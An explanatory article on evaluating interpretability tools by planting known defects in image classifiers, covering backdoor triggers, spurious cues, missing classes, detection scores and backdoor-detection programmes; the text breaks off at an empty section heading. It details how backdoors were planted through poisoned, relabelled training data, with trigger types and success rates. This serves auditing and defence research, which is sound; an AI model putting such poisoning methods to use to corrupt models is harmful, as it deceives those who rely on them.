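# Testing interpretability tools on image classifiers with planted defects

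## Why defects are planted in image classifiers

Interpretability tools are methods for examining how a trained machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. Engineers want to use them to find faults that an accuracy score doesn't show. Before trusting a tool to do this, they need evidence that it works, which is hard to get from an ordinary model because nobody knows beforehand which faults the model has. Several research groups have therefore trained image classifiers with faults they chose, then tested whether the tools reveal those faults.

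### Two models with the same score

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of numbers for the colours of its pixels, and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its prediction. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which carry out long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights until the right label tends to score highest. Engineers then measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on pictures held back from training.

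Much of the work on planted defects uses ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its classification task, which uses photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one hand-checked label from 1000 categories. The 2012 edition has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images.

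The usual network is ResNet-50. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family to fix an odd problem in which adding layers to a plain network made it less accurate. The plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of validation images wrong, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one. ResNets use shortcut connections, which add the input of a small block of layers to the block's output. The block then computes $y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x$, so its layers need to learn only the correction $\mathcal{F}$. With shortcuts, the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, and a standard copy from the software library PyTorch picks the right label out of a thousand for 76.13% of the images.

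A classifier can have a validation accuracy such as 76.13% and still have a serious defect. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained six ResNet-50s with a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the picture. These models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary validation images, but their accuracy was close to zero on images with the trigger. The validation images contain no triggers, so an engineer who compared a backdoored model with a normal one by their validation scores would have no reason to prefer either.

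### What the tools take in and give out

Feature attribution is the most common kind of tool. It takes a model, a picture and a label, and assigns each pixel a number, which software displays as a heat map over the picture. The simplest version is the gradient, which measures how fast the label's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. For a linear model such as $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, which fully describes how the output depends on the inputs. For a neural network, the gradient can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so it attributes none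 of the rise to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input.

Integrated Gradients, their own method, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline picture $x'$, usually solid black, and fades in the real picture $x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ for a score $F$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

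In the small example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. For whole images, the attributions of all pixels likewise add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the network uses it. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that the choice is controversial, and use black because most others do.

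The gradient calculation runs backwards from the label's score through the layers to the pixels, and Guided Backpropagation alters it by setting every negative value to zero at each ReLU. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids that each show where some pattern occurs in the picture. It weights each grid by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid, then adds the grids together. In ResNet-50, each grid has 7 by 7 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell therefore covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and the map shows a rough region without outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from Guided Backpropagation to recover some of the detail.

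Feature synthesis does not need an input image to explain. Given a model and a target, such as a label or a unit inside the network, it searches for an image or patch that maximizes the target's output. A person then has to work out what the result depicts. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that not needing an input image is the method's main advantage. A heat map can only show features of images the user already has, so it cannot reveal a backdoor's trigger if none of those images contain it. Most synthesis tools generate images from scratch, though one that Casper and colleagues built recombines natural images.

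Caricatures are an intermediate case, because they start from a picture. Write $f_\ell(x)$ for the list of values that layer $\ell$ produces for picture $x$. The caricature of $x$ is the picture $x'$ that makes the product $\langle f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x)\rangle$ as large as possible. The product grows when $x'$ activates the same units as $x$, and grows further when it activates them more strongly, so maximizing it exaggerates whatever the layer responded to in $x$. Denain and Steinhardt ran 512 optimization steps for each caricature, with extra constraints on the image.

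In a concept test, the user names a concept, such as stripes, and supplies pictures of it. The tool returns a number for how sensitive the model's score for a label, such as zebra, is to that concept. The best-known example is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The result is easy to read, but the user has to think of the right concept first.

Influence ranking orders all the training images by an estimate of how much each one contributed to a given prediction. If the model has learned something wrong, the images it learned this from should rank near the top. Adebayo and colleagues tried influence ranking and TCAV only briefly, and called both promising but in need of much more testing.

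### Why a convincing heat map proves little

A heat map for a photograph of a bird will often highlight the bird. This doesn't show that the tool has found what the network relies on, because a tool that ignored the network could produce much the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by comparing heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to that output. They also replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps as they went. The maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change, even as the networks lost everything they had learned.

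With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values, which separate pixels that count for a label from pixels that count against it, became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the shape of the bird stayed visible much longer. In a second experiment, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. They reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. For handwritten digits, the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit. Much of this is because the formula multiplies by the pixel's own value, which reproduces the picture's shape in the map. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did respond to both kinds of damage. This is only a weak reason to prefer them, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

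Conversely, a heat map that looks wrong may be right. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect. The tool may have erred, or the network may use the leaf because it learned from its training pictures that such butterflies sit on leaves. We can't tell from the heat map which explanation is correct.

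Two obvious checks on an interpretability tool can mislead. One is to blank out the pixels that the tool ranks highest and measure how far the network's score drops, but the score may drop only because the network was not trained on pictures with holes in them. The other is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the tool's highlighting falls inside it, but this penalizes an accurate tool when the network relies on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of would separate the tool's errors from the model's errors or from side effects of altering the picture.

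Some researchers judge attribution methods by axioms, which are conditions that any fair attribution ought to meet. Sensitivity requires that if the picture and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ too, that feature gets a non-zero share. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both violate this axiom. Implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function get the same attributions. Together with completeness and a few more conditions, these axioms single out Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) acknowledges that several different sets of axioms lead to the same method, but adds that each set fixes the type of attribution and the path from the baseline in advance. The axioms also govern only how a method divides up a score, not whether the resulting picture would lead an engineer to a fault. Integrated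 Gradients satisfies them all, yet its maps looked respectable on networks trained with meaningless labels.

### Planting the right answer

An experimenter who plants a defect in a classifier can check an interpretability tool's output against a known answer. Casper and colleagues trained a network to label any picture containing a certain smiley-emoji patch as "bullfrog". Once they have confirmed that the patch changes the label, they know which pixels are responsible, and a heat map for the bullfrog label that does not highlight the patch is wrong. They compare the task to the practical one of finding failures that a test set does not expose, except that here they can check the answers.

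If engineers use interpretability tools to audit models, someone should test whether those audits catch defects. Denain and Steinhardt call this "counterauditing", or "planting intentionally corrupted models to check that they are discovered". They compared 24 defective ResNet-50s with 12 reference models, which were trained normally and differed only in random seed. The reference models are needed because two normal training runs never produce quite the same network or heat maps, so a tool's output on a defective model is hard to interpret unless we know how much it varies among normal ones.

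The experimenter knows the right answer only for the planted fault. A network with a planted backdoor also has whatever faults it picked up from ImageNet, so a tool that points to something else fails the test but may still have found a real fault. Casper and colleagues offer the rediscovery of planted triggers as one way to gain evidence about a tool, and deny that it is a sufficient measure of the tool's value.

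### Where a fault can enter

Different defects may call for different tools, so Adebayo and colleagues (2020) sort defects by where they enter. Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$, which measures how far the network's answers on the training images $X_{\text{train}}$ are from the labels $Y_{\text{train}}$. The trained model then computes $f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$ for a new image $x_{\text{test}}$. A defect can be in the training data, the weights, or the new image.

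| Part affected | Name in the classification | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $X_{\text{train}}$ or $Y_{\text{train}}$ | Data contamination | All training birds appear against blue sky; some training labels are wrong |
| $\theta$ | Model contamination | A coding error resets weights to random values; one layer stays frozen during training |
| $x_{\text{test}}$ | Test-time contamination | The new image is of a kind absent from training; software prepares it differently from the training images |

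Most of the defects that experimenters plant belong in the first row. They make a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and changing the labels, and they make a blind spot by deleting a class. Engineers also most need tools for these defects, because they can be hard to notice. A model that has learned to recognise birds by the sky behind them will do well on every validation image in which the birds also have sky behind them, whereas resetting a network's weights produces wrong answers that anybody can notice. The categories are not sharply separated, as their authors admit, because some bugs combine several causes. For example, a backdoor enters through the training data but does no harm until someone presents an image with the trigger.

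### What one can ask of a tool

Detection means deciding whether a model has any defect, which is the easiest question to ask about it. Denain and Steinhardt do this by comparing a tool's output on a suspect model with its output on the reference models. Correctly detecting a defect would be enough reason to hold back a release, but the engineers still wouldn't know what to repair.

Localisation means finding the inputs that the defect concerns, or the pixels within an input. Denain and Steinhardt test whether images with the trigger stand out from ordinary ones, while Casper and colleagues compare heat maps with the exact area that a planted patch covers. In both designs the experimenter supplies images that contain the trigger, which an engineer with an unexamined model would not have. A method that localises a defect well may still fail to detect it. In Denain and Steinhardt's experiments,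 Integrated Gradients separated trigger images from normal ones almost perfectly but flagged only one of the six backdoored models as abnormal.

An interpretability tool is most useful when it reveals the cause of a defect. Casper and colleagues planted one backdoor by relabelling training photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", an insect. To reveal that cause, a tool has to lead a person to the idea of a fork, given the model and the suspect label but no photograph of a fork. An engineer who suspects forks can then test the idea on new photographs of them and search the training set for the relabelled images that caused the defect.

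## Choosing, planting and confirming the defects

A planted defect gives the experimenter a known right answer only if the network has learned it. If the network ignores a trigger added to a few hundred training images, an interpretability tool that finds nothing is correct, but the test would count this as a failure. So experimenters need to measure how the trained network treats the affected images before they try any tool on it. The right measurement depends on how they made the defect.

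### One defect per network

Denain and Steinhardt planted the widest range of defects. They planted one defect in each of 24 ResNet-50s, which fall into seven families. Three of the families come from training methods that other researchers had devised for good reasons.

One such method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to every training image. Engineers use it to make a classifier resistant to small changes in an image, and they normally add noise to the images it classifies after training too. Denain and Steinhardt left those images clean, so they differed from the training images. Even with the least training noise, accuracy was no higher than 40%.

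In adversarial training, a program alters each training image to increase the network's error as much as it can within a limit, and the network then trains on the altered image. The limit applied to the change in any single pixel value for two of the networks, and to the size of the change to the whole picture for four. The third method uses Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which software has repainted the photographs in the style of various paintings. Textures then do little to predict the label, so the network has to rely more on shapes.

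For the other four families, Denain and Steinhardt altered the training data. In one, they printed the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of some images, so that a network could use the number instead of recognising the object. They chose these images afresh for each batch, the small group of images a network processes at once. They chose the images for the backdoors the same way and gave all of a network's trigger images the same wrong label. They trained another three networks, each with all the images of one class deleted. They drew two of these classes at random from the full thousand and the third from the dog breeds, expecting a missing breed to be harder to notice because ImageNet has so many dogs. They trained the last network on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces.

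| Family | Networks | Settings | Accuracy on ordinary validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 3 | Noise level 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 40% at most |
| Adversarial training | 6 | Limit per pixel value 4 or 8; limit on the whole change 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 5 | Noticeably lower for most |
| Stylised images | 1 | | 60.2% |
| Class number overlaid | 4 | On 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of images | Much lower at 100%, otherwise nearly normal |
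| Backdoor | 6 | Different triggers and shares of altered images | Lower by one point at most |
| Missing class | 3 | Backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel | Almost unchanged |
| Blurred faces | 1 | | Lower by less than one point |

Denain and Steinhardt trained the 14 networks in the last four rows with exactly the same settings as their 12 reference models, using 90 passes through the training set in batches of 300 images. They downloaded the other ten networks from other research groups, some of which had used different settings. The stylised network, for example, had 60 passes in batches of 256. A tool that flags one of these ten may therefore be reacting partly to the training settings. The effect is probably small for the stylised network, since the normal networks had almost reached their best accuracy after 60 passes. But Denain and Steinhardt class the same ten networks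 as easy to notice, so their results can't fully show whether a tool flags these networks because of their training settings or because their defects are easier to notice.

### Sixteen backdoors in one network

Casper and colleagues put all their backdoors into a single ResNet-50. They fine-tuned an already trained network, continuing its training for two passes over an altered ImageNet training set. They drew the wrong labels at random from the thousand classes, and chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise, because people would later have to identify them.

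Some triggers are patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which cover about 8% of the photograph. Casper and colleagues pasted them at random positions, after varying their colours and adding noise. They also blurred the edges, because the network could otherwise have learned to react to any square with sharp borders. Other triggers are styles. A program repaints the whole photograph in the style of another picture, such as one of jellybeans, so the trigger has no particular location.

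The remaining triggers are everyday objects, like the fork that makes the network output "cicada". Casper and colleagues ran an existing object detector over the training set to find photographs containing these objects. They adjusted the detector so that they relabeled about 1 in 1,500 training images, or roughly 850, for each object. The rate for patches and styles was 1 in 3,000, or about 430 images if it applies to each trigger separately. Denain and Steinhardt altered far more of the data. Half of their backdoors involved 30% to 50% of the training images, and they acknowledge that this should make those backdoors fairly easy to detect.

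Casper and colleagues published twelve of the backdoors in 2023 and kept four secret for a competition in which other researchers tried to identify them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) later revealed these four, which all use everyday objects as triggers. The success rate in the table is the share of validation images with the trigger that receive the planted wrong label.

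| Kind | Trigger | Pictures it works on | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
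| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Object | Fork | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Object | Apple | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Object | Sandwich | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Object | Donut | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |
| Object (secret) | Spoon | Any | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
| Object (secret) | Carrot | Any | Drum | 32.2% |
| Object (secret) | Chair | Any | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Object (secret) | Potted plant | Any | Punching bag | 40.0% |

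Four of the backdoors each work on only one class of picture. They represent faults that come from a combination of features, such as a green star on a wallet. If only wallets had carried the star in training, the network could have learned that a star means "orangutan" and ignored the wallet. To prevent this, for every altered wallet, Casper and colleagues added an image of something else that had the same star but kept its correct label.

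The objects have much lower success rates than the patches and styles, even though they changed the labels of more images. One likely reason is that a pasted emoji looks nearly the same every time, whereas forks vary in size, angle and surroundings, and the detector will sometimes have missed them. The weakest backdoor, which makes the network label chairs as coho salmon, works on fewer than one in five photographs of chairs. That is still well above the one in a thousand expected from random guessing among a thousand labels. If a tool fails to reveal the chair trigger, the tool may be poor, or the network may have learned too little about chairs for a tool to show. Experimenters should publish the success rate with every result because it helps readers judge which explanation is more plausible.

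### Shortcuts and wrong labels

A spurious cue is a feature that the training pictures of a class share besides their subject. Every label is correct, whereas a backdoor needs wrong labels in the training data. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a spurious cue by placing all the birds in a training set in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. They trained a small network, with five convolutional layers and three more on top, to tell birds from dogs.

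To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, the researchers showed it pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. It answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97% of the time. This shows that the background is enough to determine the answer when there is no animal in the picture, but not that the network would ignore a dog in front of the sky. Testing that requires pictures in which the animal and the background point to different answers.

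They also trained the same kind of network on ordinary pictures of birds and dogs after swapping 10% of the labels. Its accuracy on test images was 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained on correct labels. The lower accuracy confirms that the wrong labels did harm, but anyone testing whether a tool can find mislabelled images also needs to know whether the network memorised them.

The network's accuracy on training images, 93.2%, gives a partial answer. It was presumably measured against the labels used in training, including the wrong ones. A network that learned every correct label and none of the wrong ones would score 90%, so the extra 3.2 points must come from wrong labels that the network reproduced. It had therefore memorised at least 32% of the wrong labels, and more if it got any correctly labelled images wrong. The share could be as high as 100%, and counting the wrong labels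 it reproduced would give the exact figure.

To plant a defect in the weights, Adebayo and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained copy of VGG-16, an older network design, and randomised its weights layer by layer, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. This defect needs little confirmation, because the wrong predictions are obvious.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built on the earlier work in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They give the example of an engineer who receives a network that judges arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. They recreated this kind of fault in three tasks: placing hand X-rays in one of five stages of growth, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and telling ten breeds of dog apart.

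In each task, they added a cue to the training images of one class only. For the hands, this was usually the pre-puberty class. The cue was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They included the blur because it is much less visible than the other two. They used a small network and a ResNet-50, and trained five copies of each kind of model with different random seeds.

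They then measured how far each network relied on the cue. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the label that the network predicts for an image $x$ without the cue, and $x_c$ for the same image after adding cue $c$. If $j$ is the class that carried the cue in training, the spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

It is the probability that adding the cue switches the network's prediction to the tagged class, among images the network did not already assign to that class.

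Suppose an experimenter has 250 X-rays without the tag, and the network predicts "pre-puberty" for 50 of them. The experimenter adds the tag to the other 200 and runs them through the network again. If it now predicts "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is $180/200 = 0.90$.

Leaving out the other 50 images matters most for networks that do not use the tag. Such a network would still predict "pre-puberty" for those 50 images after the experimenter added the tag. Counting them would give it a score of $50/250 = 0.20$, when the correct score is zero.

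Adebayo and colleagues call a network defective if its score is above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. In a task with five classes, that means checking 15 scores. A normal network doesn't have to score exactly zero, because a tag or stripe can hide part of the picture and change a few predictions by accident.

A score close to a cut-off needs to be measured on enough images. With 180 switches in 200 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94, so the network in the example only just qualifies as defective. With 45 switches in 50 images, the score would be the same but the interval would extend below 0.85.

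Networks that score between 0.1 and 0.85 belong to neither group. Leaving them out makes the comparison cleaner, but the tests then include only networks that rely on a cue heavily or hardly at all. The backdoor success rates of Casper and colleagues measure almost the same thing as these scores, and all eight of their object triggers would fall between the two cut-offs. Their wood-grain style, at 82.0%, would fall just below the upper one. The two teams therefore tested tools on defects of quite different strength.

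The score would also be useful for Denain and Steinhardt's networks, which were trained on images with overlaid class numbers. They describe the overlay's effect in terms of accuracy on clean images, which is nearly normal when half the training images or fewer carried a number. Accuracy on clean images doesn't measure how much the networks rely on a number when one is present. A network that saw numbers on only 10% of its training images might still predict the class from the number whenever one appears. To check, one could print a wrong number on each validation image and count how many predictions change to match it.

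Defects that have no cue to add to an image need a different check. For a missing class, Denain and Steinhardt measured accuracy on images of that class and found that it fell to zero. That result is nearly certain, since training never rewards the network for giving that label. Blurring faces affected some classes much more than others, so they compared accuracy class by class. Accuracy fell most for harmonicas, because blurring a player's face also hides much of the instrument.

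### Stark and subtle defects

Denain and Steinhardt call three of their seven families stark (noise training, adversarial training and stylised images) because these clearly lower accuracy on ordinary validation images. They call the other four subtle because these leave that accuracy almost unchanged and affect only certain inputs. The distinction matters for judging tools because measuring accuracy is enough to reveal a stark defect.

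Whether a drop leaves accuracy "almost unchanged" depends on what the engineer can compare the network with. Denain and Steinhardt cite evidence that ImageNet validation accuracy varies with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points when networks are retrained with different random seeds. A backdoor that lowers accuracy by a full point therefore puts the network ten standard deviations from normal. An engineer with a dozen normal networks would notice the drop, but one with only the backdoored network would not.

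A missing class is harder to notice. Each class has about 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and a typical ResNet-50 classifies about 38 of those correctly. Losing all 38 lowers overall accuracy by 0.08 points, which is less than the typical difference between networks trained with different seeds. Even the engineer with a dozen normal networks could not detect this from overall accuracy, but listing accuracy by class would make it obvious.

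Sorting whole families also puts some networks in the wrong group. The clearest case is the network whose training images all had the class number in the corner. Denain and Steinhardt classify its defect as subtle, like those of the rest of its family, but they also report that the overlay has a large effect on validation accuracy at this setting. This network can learn to read the numbers and little else, whereas one trained with numbers on only half the images must still learn to recognise objects in the other half. The clean validation images have no numbers. If a tool flags this network but misses the other three in the family, it has detected a stark defect, which should not raise its score for subtle defects.

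The network with the weakest adversarial training is at the other extreme, with a limit of 0.01 on the whole change to a picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, which usually run from 0 to 1 in this kind of training. If the program spreads the change evenly, each number moves by $0.01/\sqrt{150528}$, or about 0.00003. The smallest step in an ordinary image file is $1/255$, or about 0.004, which is 150 times larger, so this network has in effect trained on ordinary photographs.

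Denain and Steinhardt write that stark families always cause a significant drop in accuracy, but they claim a noticeable drop for only most of the adversarially trained networks. The network with the 0.01 limit is the most likely exception. Three of their five tools did not flag it, which may have been correct.

It would be better to grade each network by its behaviour. One measure is the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, compared with the spread among reference models. The other is the change in behaviour on affected images, measured, for example, by a backdoor's success rate or a spurious score. The fully overlaid network would then count as stark, and the weakest adversarial one might not count as defective. The family is still worth recording, because it gives the cause of the fault and may explain why a tool succeeds or fails.

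Grading by behaviour still requires someone to decide which images are ordinary. The fully overlaid network does badly on clean photographs, but it would probably do extremely well on validation images with the correct number in the corner. An engineer's validation images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they would probably share the flaw, as with the birds in front of the sky. The engineer would then miss a defect that is obvious in the experiment.

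### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Training a network from scratch takes a lot of computation. Denain and Steinhardt needed 2,340 passes over ImageNet for their 14 altered networks and 12 reference models. Casper and colleagues needed two passes because they started from a network that someone else had already trained.

Training from scratch allows a clean comparison. Apart from the random seed, each of the 14 networks differs from the reference models only in its planted defect, so a consistent difference in a tool's output must come from the defect. Fine-tuning makes the cause of a difference harder to identify. Casper and colleagues' fine-tuned network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, nearly three times the largest loss among Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored networks. Some of the loss may come from the wrong labels and some from the additional training.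 Separating the two would require fine-tuning the original network for two passes on unaltered images. Casper and colleagues did not need this control because they asked which trigger belonged to a given wrong label, not whether the network was abnormal.

The number of defects per network also determines what a test can measure. A network with sixteen backdoors is only one case in a test of detection, and any tool that flags it is correct. In a test of whether tools reveal triggers, the same network provides sixteen cases, since each backdoor has its own wrong label. These cases are not fully independent because they share one set of weights, so a tool that happens to suit this network may do better on many of the triggers.

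Denain and Steinhardt avoid this problem by using many networks, but they generally have just one for each setting, so a single unlucky training run could change a result. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used five seeds per model type and found that results varied little between runs, with standard errors typically between 0.01 and 0.05 on the similarity scores they used to compare heat maps.

Fine-tuned networks have the advantage of resembling what many engineers receive. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that organisations often take models from outside suppliers or public collections, or adapt existing ones, and can see little or none of the original training data. Their engineers have to look for faults in the finished network.

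### Larger collections and assembled models

Reese and colleagues describe a programme that produced far larger collections of planted defects. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran it to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. It started in 2020 and later extended to language models and other systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard for the detectors, and the programme made its sets of models available to other researchers.

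*DeBUGCN* (2025) describes one of the early sets, which it uses to test a backdoor detector. The set has 752 ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks. All classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads, and more than 400 have a backdoor. The triggers vary in colour, shape and size, and every class has some poisoned images.

An experimenter can estimate a detector's false alarm rate much more precisely with hundreds of normal networks than with 12 reference models. The second design also helps show whether a method works only on ResNets. But artificial road signs are much simpler than the photographs in ImageNet, and the set contains only one type of defect. The networks without a backdoor may also have faults that nobody planted, since Reese and colleagues report that models often pick up exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data.

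Another approach is to assemble a defective model from working parts instead of training it to be defective. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, made 130 such models, covering 18 types of unwanted reliance on attributes such as colour, background or the apparent gender of a person. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the unwanted attribute. For example, a bird recogniser that relies on beaches returns a low random score if the object detector finds no bird. If it finds a bird, the model returns the full bird score when the second detector finds a beach, and reduces that score by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

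The experimenter can set the strength of the defect by choosing $\alpha$. Suppose the bird score is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The model returns 0.8 for a bird on a beach and $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ for a bird in a forest. With $\alpha = 1$, both birds get 0.8 and the defect disappears. Li and colleagues write that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance, which does not fit this calculation. It would fit if the model multiplied the score by $1 - \alpha$.

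Assembled models avoid much of the uncertainty about whether the defect was planted successfully, because the rule is part of the program. But they depend on the second detector. If it mistakes a desert for a beach, the model's real defect differs from the intended one. A more serious limitation is that the shortcut is not in the weights of any one network. A caricature could not reveal it, because no layer of the object detector has learned to connect birds with beaches. Assembled models therefore suit tools that choose input images and study the resulting scores, such as the AI agent of Li and colleagues, much better than tools that examine a network's internal layers.

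## Testing whether a tool notices that a model is defective

After confirming that a network learned its planted defect, the experimenter checks whether a tool's output on that network looks unusual. Denain and Steinhardt measure how much the output differs from the outputs on their 12 reference models, and express this difference as a multiple of the differences among the reference models.

### The anomaly score

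Take a picture $x$ and a tool $E$, and write $E(f, x)$ for the image that the tool produces for network $f$, such as a heat map or a caricature. Call the reference models $g_1, \dots, g_n$, with $n = 12$, and let $d$ measure how different two images are. The anomaly score of $f$ on $x$ is

$$A(f, E, x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d\big(E(f,x),\, E(g_i,x)\big)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d\big(E(g_i,x),\, E(g_j,x)\big)}$$

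The numerator is the average distance from the suspect network's heat map to the 12 reference heat maps. The denominator is the average distance between two reference heat maps, taken over all 66 pairs. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, these averages are 0.33 and 0.22. The score is $0.33/0.22 = 1.5$, so the suspect network's heat map is on average 50% farther from the reference heat maps than they are from each other. A normal network should score about 1.

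Denain and Steinhardt use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) for $d$. LPIPS runs both images through a network that already recognises objects and compares the values inside that network. In the main results, the network is AlexNet, an early image classifier. LPIPS distances agree well with people's judgements of similarity. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be a poor choice because moving a thin line sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, while a person sees almost no change.

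A network's overall score is its average over 50 photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet test images. Caricatures also depend on the layer, so Denain and Steinhardt average caricature scores over seven layers as well. A tool detects a defective network if the network's overall score is higher than that of every reference model. The size of the margin doesn't matter. If the highest reference model scores 1.09, a suspect network is detected whether it scores 1.10 or 1.50.

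### How often the rule flags a normal network

A thirteenth normal network, trained with a new seed and tested in the same way, would differ from the 12 reference models only in its seed, so each of the 13 would be equally likely to have the highest score. The new network would therefore have a 1 in 13 chance (about 7.7%) of scoring above the other twelve and being flagged by mistake. To lower the false alarm rate to 1% with this rule, an engineer would need 99 reference models.

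The calculation only works if the experimenter scores the reference models in the same way as the new one. Each reference model has to be left out of its own comparison, because its heat map has a distance of zero from itself, which is easy to include in the average by mistake. Suppose the most unusual reference model is on average 0.24 away from the other eleven. Its score should be $0.24/0.22 = 1.09$. If the experimenter counts the zero and divides by twelve, the average falls to $0.24 \times 11/12 = 0.22$ and the score to 1.00. A new normal network at a distance of 0.23 scores 1.05, so the rule would pass it if the zero is left out but flag it if the zero is counted. Even with the zeros left out, each reference model is compared with eleven others and the new network with twelve, but this makes little difference.

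The paper defines the score as a sum over all 12 reference models and doesn't specify whether the sum excludes a reference model when that model is being scored. The scores that Denain and Steinhardt released with their networks and test images can settle this. For any picture, the scores of the 12 reference models average exactly 1 if each model was excluded from its own comparison, and $11/12$, or about 0.92, if it was included. The detection results, discussed below, also give some evidence.

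### Why this should be an easy test

Reference models that differ only in seed are very alike. Denain and Steinhardt cite evidence that accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 percentage points, even on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with deliberately corrupted images. Normal networks in use also differ in design and training settings, and including such varied networks in the reference set would increase the distances between the reference heat maps. If the average distance rose from 0.22 to 0.30, the suspect network in the example would score 1.1 instead of 1.5, and some unusual reference models might well score higher than 1.1.

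Denain and Steinhardt chose the narrow set so that a tool passes if a defect changes its output even slightly more than a new seed does. They draw no strong conclusion when a tool passes, but treat a failure as strong evidence that the tool is not sensitive enough to the defect.

An engineer would rarely have a set of normal reference models. Someone who buys a finished network can't usually retrain it 12 times, and for a large new model the only available references may be older models. The new model would then look abnormal just because it is new. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that later tests might instead compare a model's behaviour with a specification of what it should do, but they don't propose a way to do this.

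### Which tools caught which defects

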